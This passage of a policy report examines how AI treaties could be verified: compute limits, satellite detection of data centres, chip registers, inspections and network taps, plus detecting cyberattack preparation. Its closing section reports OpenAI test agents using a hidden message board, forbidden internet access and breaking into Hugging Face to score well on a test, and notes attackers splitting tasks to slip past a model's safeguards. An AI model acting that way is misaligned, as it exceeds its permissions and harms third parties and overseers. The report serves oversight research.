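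Teague and colleagues therefore consider a mine or an ordinary industrial building a more likely hiding place. Technicians can reach the equipment, and lorries delivering it attract little attention. A disguised building would still have to release its heat, which may make it easier to find once it is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centres with specialised components other than chips. These records could provide evidence of a site even if no sensor detects its heat.

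### How much power a training run needs

Treaty proposals usually limit the total computation in a training run, measured in FLOP, so monitors need to convert this into a number of chips and an amount of power. Suppose each H100 performs 4×10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about 40% of its advertised peak for a common number format. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip completes

4×10¹⁴ × 7.8×10⁶ ≈ 3.1×10²¹ FLOP

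A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore needs about 320 chips, which draw about 0.3 megawatts at one kilowatt each. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used around 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. Doing that in 90 days would take about 160,000 chips and 160 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits on training compute in four treaty proposals. Scher and colleagues (2025) propose banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those above 10²². Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose a ban at 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Aguirre (2025) propose requiring a licence at 10²⁵ and a ban at 10²⁷. The last column of the table shows how long a 10-megawatt site, with about 10,000 H100s, would take to reach each limit.

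| FLOP | Meaning | Chips for 90 days | Power | Time at a 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins (Scher and colleagues) | 3 | 3 kW | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | 320 | 0.3 MW | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | Ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues), licence (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | 3,200 | 3 MW | 29 days |
| 5×10²⁶ | Grok 4, roughly | 160,000 | 160 MW | 4 years |
| 10²⁷ | Ban (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | 320,000 | 320 MW | 8 years |

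Satellites could play a large part in enforcing the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. They could not enforce 10²⁴, because the smallest site they could detect would pass that limit in three days, and an operator willing to take 90 days would need only a thirtieth of the power. The lower limits would need the chip registers and inspections that their supporters also propose. These results don't depend much on the power assumed for each chip. Using Teague and colleagues' figure of 1.5 to 2 kilowatts would raise the power needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP to only about 0.5 or 0.6 megawatts.

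A limit on computing speed is better suited to satellite monitoring than a limit on total computation, because an operator can't get around it by running a small site for longer. Miotti and colleagues would ban speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre would ban speeds above 10²⁰. At the computing speed per megawatt assumed here, those limits correspond to sites of about 25 and 250 megawatts, both above Clymer's 10-megawatt limit.

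### What the building is doing

Finding a large AI data centre reveals little about whether anyone is training a model there. Its owner can use the same chips to train a model, answer customers' questions or run experiments, and the cooling towers look the same in each case. Epoch AI warns that a site may not be used for a single training run, and that many tenants can share it.

A data centre's tenant can also change without visible construction. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the original Colossus and Anthropic as its user. Agreements to rent computing capacity are often secret, so an analyst could estimate the site's power to within 40% and still misidentify the company using it.

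Average electricity use also doesn't show whether an AI data centre is training one large model or serving millions of users. Epoch AI says these sites typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity, with idle time and maintenance accounting for the rest. A site that draws 70% could be doing either.

Rapid changes in power use might be more informative. The training rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues simulated repeats about once a second, so a meter that records 15-minute averages would miss it. Monitors would need to measure the site's own supply several times a second, which would probably require the operator's cooperation. Network traffic is also hard to use from a distance. When chips in one building exchange results during training, the data stay on the internal network, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator could disconnect that network from the outside world.

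Monitors can't know whether a large site is breaking a limit without seeing what its chips are computing. Once they find the building, though, they at least know where to ask for an inspection.

### Smaller and scattered runs

Frontier sites are getting larger, but developers need less power than before to train a model of a given ability. Epoch AI thinks the original GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, probably used about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. With their servers, these would have drawn roughly 20 megawatts. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which did at least as well as GPT-4 on many common tests, on 2,048 chips in about two months. That cluster probably drew two or three megawatts, less than any site Clymer's program is known to have found. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, and the company would have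 needed more computation for earlier experiments.

More efficient chips account for part of the trend. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled about every ten months. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

Better training methods probably reduce the power needed for a given capability more than better chips do. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. If training methods and chips both kept improving at their current rates, the power needed for a fixed capability would fall by a factor of about four a year. A model that takes 160 megawatts to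 train today could be trained with 10 megawatts two years from now. If only the chips improved, the same reduction would take nearly eight years.

The faster estimate may not apply to a small secret site. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computation, and concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than earlier estimates implied. A fixed treaty limit would still weaken over time, but possibly more slowly than the faster estimate suggests.

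An operator could also divide a run among several buildings. In November 2025, Epoch AI guessed that companies would mostly keep each run at one site for the next two years, because single sites were growing fast enough and links between sites add points of failure. That forecast concerns companies that have no reason to hide their runs, and a government evading a treaty might accept a slower and less reliable run so that it could use smaller buildings.

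Splitting a 160-megawatt training run across sites below 10 megawatts each would take at least 17 sites. Ordinary training requires a constant exchange of results, which is difficult over long distances. Newer methods let each site work alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. In an early demonstration in late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model across several countries using about 6×10²² FLOP. This showed the approach can work, but Grok 4's training run used about 8,000 times as much computation.

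Having more sites also gives monitors more chances to find one. If each of the 17 had a 5% chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 58%

The sites would also have to send data to one another over outside cables, whereas a single building can keep all its traffic inside. Encryption would hide the contents, and the volume of traffic might look like that of ordinary cloud computing. But if monitors found one site, they could trace its connections and suppliers to look for the other 16.

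## Tracking AI chips and checking what they compute

Satellites may miss AI data centres that draw less than about 10 megawatts, and even a huge site looks the same from above whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Several researchers therefore propose tracking chips from the factory to the building where they are installed, then checking what they compute.

### Why follow chips instead of searching for buildings

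Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres, but in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* they give four reasons to expect tracking chips to be more reliable. A hidden data centre may be hard to detect. Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, so a search might have to find many small buildings instead of one large one. Chips are also closer than buildings to the activity that a treaty would regulate, and only a few companies make them.

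A chip is in only one place at a time, and governments can restrict who gets it, whereas anyone can copy the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms (United Nations, *Verification of Frontier AI*, 2025).

Tracking starts with an inventory of existing chips. Owners declare their chips, and inspectors visit to count them and install cameras that would show if any were removed. New chips are registered at the factory. The inventory is harder than registering new chips because it has to cover chips that companies sold before anyone was keeping track.

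### From the factory to the data centre

The supply chain is very narrow at the start and widens at the end.

| Step | Who does it | What a register could record |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography (printing circuits on silicon) | ASML makes all the most advanced machines | Where each machine is, which limits how many chips a country can make |
| Fabrication | A few companies, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China | How many chips each customer ordered |
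| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Deliveries to each chip company |
| Packaging (joining processor and memory) | TSMC and a few contractors | A serial number for each finished chip |
| Sale | Nvidia, Huawei and other designers, then server makers and resellers | The buyer and delivery address |
| Installation | Many data-centre owners | The building and rack |

Auditors can check one production step against another. An Nvidia H100 uses five stacks of memory, so five million stacks should yield a million finished chips. If the packaging company reports only 900,000, auditors can ask where the other 500,000 stacks went.

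Tracking chips requires knowing who the real buyer is as well as how many were made. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that China's Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside chips, from TSMC. Huawei's 910C chip contains two dies, so the purchase was enough for up to a million chips. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made, but not who was really buying them. US officials considered fining TSMC $1 billion and introduced a rule requiring chip factories to check their customers more closely.

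### Counting chips like uranium

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement would build on existing chip export controls.

Nuclear inspectors' method of checking a site's records against its inventory would also work for chips. Chips are easier to count than the liquids and powders in a reprocessing plant, because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. But chips leave no residue like the uranium particles that inspectors found in Tehran, so swabbing a room would not reveal that it had once held them.

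The chip register would also have to be nearly complete. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 3,200 H100s, or 0.016% of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips in the world. A register that covered 99.9% of those chips would still leave out about 20,000, enough for six such runs at once.

Inspectors would have little time to notice missing chips, because chips are ready to use, whereas most uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. A group of 100,000 missing H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, so a yearly inventory would come far too late.

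The greatest benefit of a register may be that inspectors could establish a violation without proving what the owner of the chips was computing. Possessing a large number of unregistered chips would itself be a violation, as possessing an undeclared enrichment plant is.

### What smuggling shows

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but many have reached China anyway. In a 2025 working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders knew about where the chips had gone.

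Some cases are large. CNAS cites a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, and the arrest of three people in Singapore on suspicion of diverting $390 million worth of servers. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* lists reported cases that range from six older chips to many thousands and total about 157,000. Epoch AI cautions that some chips probably appear in evidence of both diversion and resale.

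Trade records show much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or about 270 chips at the $50,000 per chip implied by the order above. That is 0.2% of the CNAS median for 2024 alone. C4ADS also studied Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose owners may have ties to China. Its unclear ownership makes its chips harder to trace, but doesn't show that they went to China.

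This record is good evidence that a register of existing chips would be incomplete. It is weaker evidence that a register of new chips under a treaty would be incomplete too, because the Chinese government had no reason to help enforce American export controls. If China and the United States both signed an agreement, inspectors from each country could audit the same factories. But private traders did much of the known smuggling, and a government that wanted to divert chips would have far more resources.

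### Checking a declared site

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, separates declared work from undeclared work. For declared work, inspectors have to confirm that the owner produced a model the way it says it did, and that the model has the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared work, they have to establish that known sites did no other work and that no hidden sites exist.

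Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, since counting chips and installing cameras requires no new technology. A visit confirms that the registered chips are present, but not what they are computing.

A chip could also report its approximate location remotely. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time t, the chip's distance from the server is at most

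d = ct/2

where c is about 300 km per millisecond. A reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 600 km away. Slow equipment can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area without revealing the exact building. The result is only as reliable as the protection around the secret key, and Scher and Thiergart think most chips would need better security.

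To check for undeclared work, inspectors can compare what a site declares with what it could have done:

Unexplained computation = chips × time × speed − declared computation

At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could do about 3.1×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the owner would have to account for about 97% of that computation to rule out a secret run. With 100,000 chips, the share rises to 99.7%. Large nuclear plants present the same difficulty.

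Power meters help inspectors estimate the total computation chips have done, because chips draw more electricity when they work harder. Inspectors would then need to calculate how much power the declared work should have used, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Inspectors can also use devices called network taps to copy the data that chips send. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Far more traffic passes between the chips inside, and Cankaya expects that monitors would have to introduce taps on those links gradually.

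The taps can store a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the data, so that inspectors don't see the owner's secrets straight away. Any change to the data would almost certainly change the hash, so if the owner later hands over the data, inspectors can tell whether it has been altered. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording traffic in this way for a whole group of chips instead of monitoring each one. It builds on work including *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), which suggested a "digital perimeter" around a site.

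A simpler method is to limit how fast data can move. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly send text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and only a slow connection to anything else. If that slow connection carried 10 megabytes a second, it could send more than 1,000 long text answers every second but would take about 28 hours to send one full update for a model with a trillion parameters (at one byte each).

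The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limiting the data rate between AI chips slowed training more than it slowed answering questions. The limits cause less delay for training methods that rarely exchange results between chips, and nobody has publicly tested those methods on the largest models under such limits.

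### Re-running a sample of the work

Traffic records become much more useful if inspectors can repeat some of the computation. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, while the owner keeps a record of the data, settings and intermediate versions. Inspectors would then re-run short segments of the training and check whether the results match the snapshots. The paper also proposes tracking the chip supply, since the check only covers chips that inspectors know about.

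Inspectors don't need to repeat much of the work, because the formula for nasal swabs applies here too. If a share f of the records is false, n random checks have a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding at least one false record. With 1% false records and 300 checks, this is about 95%. The chance hardly depends on the total number of records, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion as for a million. But the owner must commit to the records before learning which ones inspectors will check.

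The number of checks rises quickly as the violation gets smaller. The table again uses the site with 10,000 H100s and assumes that every record covers an equal amount of work over 90 days.

| Computation behind false records | Share of the site's work | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 32% | 8 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.2% | 92 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 0.32% | About 930 |
| 10²² FLOP | 0.032% | About 9,300 |

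The formula also assumes that a false record always fails the check. If half of false records passed, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of detecting a false record at a site where 1% of records are false. Accurate records that fail the check are a worse problem. If 1% of them failed, a site with no false records would produce about three mismatches in 300 checks on average, and inspectors would see at least one mismatch 95% of the time.

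Even honest records can fail to match when a computation is repeated, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. A comment on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objects that exact repetition requires every part of the software to behave identically, and that one update could break it without anyone noticing. Some AI companies reportedly already train models with reproducible software, with little loss of speed, but their experience doesn't cover everything a large data centre runs. Inspectors could also accept small differences, as long as they could distinguish them from differences caused by false records.

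Re-running a computation requires access to the owner's code, data and models, which are commercial and sometimes military secrets. Scher and Thiergart thought this would require a computing centre that both sides trusted, which they called "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to avoid needing one. Network taps would record which chip did each piece of work and when, and other machines with no outside connection would repeat a random sample of the work. Each side would have to trust only small, simple devices that calculate hashes, compare results and control what information leaves.

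Parts of this now exist as prototypes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200s. A pilot can show that the parts work together, but a large data centre has thousands of racks, and its owner may not want to cooperate.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and grouped the available methods into six layers. If fully developed, each layer could in principle be enough on its own to verify compliance.

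| Layer | What it verifies | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which code, model and data the chip used | Some versions are already common, but others need years of work and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Owners could add them to existing chips, though the best versions need redesigned hardware |
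| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared work explains all the computing | Owners could add these too, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Ready to use |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree | Simple, and other treaties provide precedents |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Agencies already do this, and may not need the other country's consent |

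The layers that are ready today all depend on people, and nobody knows how often they would detect a violation. Baker and colleagues think owners could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined would need years of research, although they thought one kind of secure add-on processor could be ready for existing chips in less than two years.

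Several layers help most when they fail independently, as with the combined indicators described earlier. Taps and sensors might fail together, because both need secure computers to analyse their results, and a flaw in those computers could weaken both.

The scheme covers only large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as those using thousands of AI chips for several months, far more than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need. They also point out that confirming compliance with a technical rule, such as a limit on computation, does not show that the rule prevents the danger. Harack expects severe political resistance to detailed checks on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, which a network tap at a data centre would not cover.

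### How many chips could stay hidden

The most specific public estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI development, take joint control of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that both can audit. The group estimates with 80% confidence that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both governments acted competently, China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

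Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, summarises how investigators would find AI chips. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and the team behind the scenario expects them to find about 98.5% of all chips. In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, calls this modelling a best guess and says team members had different intuitions about it. The figures are therefore expert judgements that nobody has tested against a real search.

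Two comparisons suggest that the upper end may be too low. The roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expected to remain unaccounted for are 5% of today's 20 million. The CNAS median of 140,000 smuggled chips is about 0.7% of that total, and would be a larger share of the smaller 2024 stock. Neither figure is quite comparable, because both describe a world without joint audits. "Unambiguous evidence" is also a high standard, so the United States might have good reason to suspect a project that it could not prove existed.

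A small share can still be a lot of chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Repeating a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 72 days at the low end and about five days at the high end.

The AI Futures Project argues in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that a secret project would still fall behind, with about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to stay hidden and to use the best legal AI systems for its research without monitors noticing. The group's estimate of hidden chips leaves out any chance of discovering the project later. The group calculates that the project would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, and puts the chance of China doing so undetected at less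 than 10%.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China could gain without winning, since slowing the United States might be reason enough to sign an agreement and cheat on it. This is a good objection to the claim that cheating would not be worthwhile. It is a reason to think China is more likely to try hiding chips, but it does not change the estimate of how many China could hide.

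The 10% figure also depends on how quickly research ideas reach the secret project. A government that can hide chips only once can still keep learning from published research. Plan A therefore limits improvements in AI software and lets the legal supply of chips grow. This approach shrinks the hidden share every year, but Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that it also makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, companies could quickly use all those chips to develop more powerful AI. Monitors would therefore have to detect violations quickly even at the legal sites, which are the easiest to watch.

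Another of the blog's readers objected to the monitoring itself, fearing that Plan A would give two governments real-time oversight of all computing. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that the rules would mainly cover specialised chips costing around $40,000 each, not phones or laptops, and that hundreds of ordinary chips are a poor substitute for one of them. That reply holds only while dangerous AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. The blogger accepts that two countries that distrust each other will no longer be able to verify an agreement once someone can train such a system on a university laboratory's equipment.

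## Preparation for cyberattacks, including attacks by AI agents

A group can prepare a cyberattack with a few ordinary computers, so monitors have no shipments to count or unusual buildings to photograph. The evidence is in records that companies keep for other reasons, such as logins, network traffic and bills for rented servers. It is split among different companies, and the victim may hold the most useful part without recognising it.

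### The stages of an intrusion

| Stage | What the intruder does | What it leaves | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reads about the target and scans its computers for weaknesses | Connection attempts | The target, and researchers who study scanning |
| Infrastructure | Rents servers, registers web addresses or takes over other people's routers | Registrations, payments, servers set up alike | Hosting companies, security researchers, intelligence agencies |
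| Entry | Uses a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee | A login or an odd request in a log | The victim |
| Quiet presence | Explores the network and keeps a way back in | Staff accounts active at odd times, small regular connections to outside servers | The victim, if it keeps the records |
| Effect | Copies data, or locks, wipes or shuts down systems | Large transfers, or systems that stop working | The victim, and the public if a service fails |

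Scanning is too common to give much warning of an attack. The older of the internet's two address systems has about 4.3 billion addresses, and free software released in 2013 can probe nearly all the public ones from one fast computer in under an hour. Researchers, security companies and criminals scan all the time. A probe of a power company's server is therefore very weak evidence that anyone has singled out that company. Some search engines also publish what their scans find, so an intruder can study a target without sending it anything.

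Setting up infrastructure is the first stage of an attack that outsiders have much chance of recognising. Intruders often set up their servers the same way each time, so researchers who know one server can search for others like it while the future victim still sees nothing.

Entry leaves a record on the victim's systems, but defenders may not know what to look for. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the breaches that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025. Attackers got in through software flaws in 32% of them and by tricking employees over the phone in 11%. On average, attackers began using a flaw an estimated seven days before the software's maker released a fix.

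Once inside a network, careful intruders use its own administrative tools and real staff accounts instead of bringing their own software, a practice called living off the land. If an administrator's account copies a password database at midnight, the administrator may be repairing a fault, or an intruder may have the password. The login record is clear, but it would look the same in either case. Intruders also establish themselves in routers and other equipment at the edge of the network, which usually can't run the software that detects them elsewhere.

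### Spying and sabotage look alike

Western governments and companies say that a hacking group they call Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese state, which China denies. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) and its partners reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The group studied each target at length before breaking in, then relied on valid accounts and on tools already present in the victim's systems, a technique known as living off the land.

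Spies use these methods too. Both spies and saboteurs need to get into a network, learn its layout and stay hidden, and their actions may differ only at the last step, when the spy copies files or the saboteur shuts something down. The US agencies inferred from the systems Volt Typhoon entered that it was preparing for sabotage. Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory* explains that the group's choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit traditional espionage. The group seemed to want a foothold from which it could reach the equipment that runs physical machinery.

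An intruder's choice of target can be strong evidence of what the intruder wants. Suppose officials think that one in ten state-backed intrusions is preparation for sabotage and the rest are spying, which gives odds of 1 to 9. Stolen passwords and careful hiding are about equally common in both, so finding them barely changes the odds. If saboteurs are ten times as likely as spies to break into a water company, finding the intruder there raises the odds of sabotage to 10 to 9, or a probability of about 53%, which still leaves officials unsure of the intruder's purpose.

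Attackers can spend months preparing for sabotage. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. They had entered the power companies' networks at least six months earlier, which would have given defenders ample time to respond if anyone had recognised the intrusion. After defenders recognise an intrusion, they could have very little time to respond, because an intruder already in position may need only minutes to act.

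### How long intruders stay hidden

By September 2019, intruders had broken into SolarWinds, whose software thousands of organisations used to manage their networks. From March 2020, the company unknowingly sent out updates that contained the intruders' code, and about 18,000 customers installed one. The code could wait up to two weeks before contacting its operators, and its traffic resembled the software's own. The operators, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, used this access against about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

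The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020, nearly nine months after the first malicious updates, when its staff questioned why an employee's account had a second phone registered to it. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from its copy of the software in May 2020, about six months before the operation was understood, but the outside experts it called in did not find the cause.

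Investigators call the time between entry and discovery *dwell time*. Mandiant reported a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024 but far below the 416 days it reported for 2011. For espionage, the 2025 median was 122 days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average of 393 days for intrusions that used BRICKSTORM. Intruders install this malware on equipment that has no detection software, which gives them a hidden way back into the network.

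Part of the long decline since 2011 comes from a change in the attackers. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money, so they have to make themselves known. In 2025, attackers were the first to tell the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. Across all cases, attackers gave the first notice in 14%, outsiders such as police or security companies did so in 34%, and victims found the evidence themselves in 52%.

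These figures cover only intrusions that someone found and Mandiant investigated. If nobody ever finds 40 of every 100 intrusions, half of the other 60, or 30, come to light within 14 days. The median for all 100 is the time it takes to find 50, or 83% of the 60, which could be months. If at least half of all intrusions are never found, the true median has no upper limit. A patient state preparing for a future war is the kind of intruder most likely to be missing from the count.

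Late discovery also means losing evidence, because many organisations keep logs for 90 days. If they discover an intruder on day 393, the logs from the first 303 days are gone, including the record of how the intruder got in. After five years, the remaining logs would cover about 5% of the intrusion.

### Sharing records, setting traps and searching

*Shared telemetry* means combining computer records from many organisations. An odd connection that one company would ignore may be important if it appears at 30 companies. After FireEye published signs of the SolarWinds operation, other organisations could search their own records for the same signs.

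Even large security companies seem to see only a small part of what attackers do. In 2020, researchers led by Xander Bouwman compared two leading commercial lists of the web addresses, files and other traces that attackers leave. For 22 groups of attackers that both sellers tracked, the lists overlapped by an average of only 2.5% to 4%. If the lists were independent samples, this would suggest that each covered well under a tenth of the traces. But the sellers have different customers, so the lists probably aren't independent, and the true coverage could be higher. Still, the small overlap is a good reason to share lists and to doubt that a search based on only one would find most intruders.

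*Decoys* are fake computers, files or accounts that no employee needs. Anyone who touches one is either lost or intruding, so decoys cause few false alarms. The chance of catching an intruder depends on how much it explores. If 5% of the machines on a network are decoys and the intruder tries machines at random, the chance that it touches at least one decoy in 20 tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With three tries the chance is only 14%. In an experiment published in 2021, more than 130 professional testers attacked a practice network for two days. Decoys hampered them, most of all when they had been told that decoys were there. This is fairly good evidence that decoys slow skilled people down, but a two-day test is a poor substitute for an attack by an intruder who can spend months learning which machines are real.

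*Threat hunting* means searching for intruders when no alarm has sounded. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's edition of the Volt Typhoon advisory, urges operators to hunt for the group's activity. Mandiant also recommends hunting but does not measure how often it succeeds. US hunters have found Volt Typhoon in several industries, so the method can work, but these discoveries don't show how much the hunters missed.

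Staged break-ins give some idea of how often defenders miss intrusions. In 2023 a CISA team broke into a US federal agency as a test, and the agency did not notice for five months. One agency is far too few to estimate that rate, but the testers knew when the intrusion began, which avoids the main weakness of dwell-time figures.

*Tracking infrastructure* can let investigators warn victims who would never have noticed an intrusion themselves. In November 2023 the FBI told a small electricity and water company in Littleton, Massachusetts, that Volt Typhoon might be in its network. Investigators found that the group had been there for more than 300 days. The following month the FBI removed the group's software from hundreds of hijacked routers in American homes and small offices. Researchers reported in 2024 that the group had rebuilt part of its router network, so the disruption was probably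 temporary.

### What an AI company can see

AI gives defenders a new place to look for signs of attack preparation. When someone uses a model over the internet, the requests and answers pass through the provider's computers. The provider can see what the user asks for, which tools the model runs and how quickly requests arrive, and it can link accounts that share payment details or behave alike.

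Anthropic used such information to uncover an espionage campaign that it made public in November 2025. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and warned the targets. It blamed a Chinese state-backed group, which it said had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. The operators claimed to be testing security for legitimate clients and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

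*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, notes that the attacks used familiar tools and techniques. The difference was that AI could try so many approaches. This also made the campaign easier for Anthropic to recognise, because it had evidence of all 30 intrusions, while each victim could see only its own.

However, the company acted only after some of the break-ins had succeeded, and nobody knows how many similar campaigns it missed. Several security researchers also complained that it published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

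Providers have trouble with false alarms too. While investigating a break-in in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face sent the attacker's commands to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Relaxing them would help defenders but also let more attackers through. Checking who the customer is could help, as it does for companies that sell DNA.

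Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which kept sensitive data inside the company. An attacker who did the same would keep their activity hidden from the model's developer. A large downloadable model can run on one or two servers with eight chips each. By the rule of thumb used earlier, these servers draw roughly 8 to 16 kilowatts, about as much as the small laboratory in the earlier example.

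Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American models. If that gap holds and developers keep releasing models for download, a provider may have only about six months to watch for misuse of a new ability before attackers can download a model with a similar ability and use it privately. The same limit applies to detecting people who want a model's help with biological weapons, although they may still need to order DNA.

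### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

The attackers in the July break-in were AI agents (models that can carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI says it did not intend the attack and the agents were trying to score well in a cybersecurity test. They were not preparing a catastrophe, but the case is unusually useful because both the victim and OpenAI later published their records.

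| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An OpenAI alert led staff to the message board, but they decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | A second alert led staff to shut down a compromised internal service, and tests resumed two days later |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
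| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert showed OpenAI unusual activity on its internal systems |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. Nine days passed between the start of the break-in and the discovery of its source. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, counts a week between the end of the attack and that discovery, and calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate.

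Hugging Face did better. It used AI to sort its security alerts and detected the intrusion within days from several signals that occurred together. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

OpenAI had plenty of evidence before the attack (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had sent some 70,000 messages on a system that the company ran, and they often wrote out their reasoning plainly. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, which was enough time to prevent it. But the staff who saw the message board thought it safe to continue, and the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't realise how important it was. As at the Justice Department in 2020, people misjudged evidence that their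 sensors had detected.

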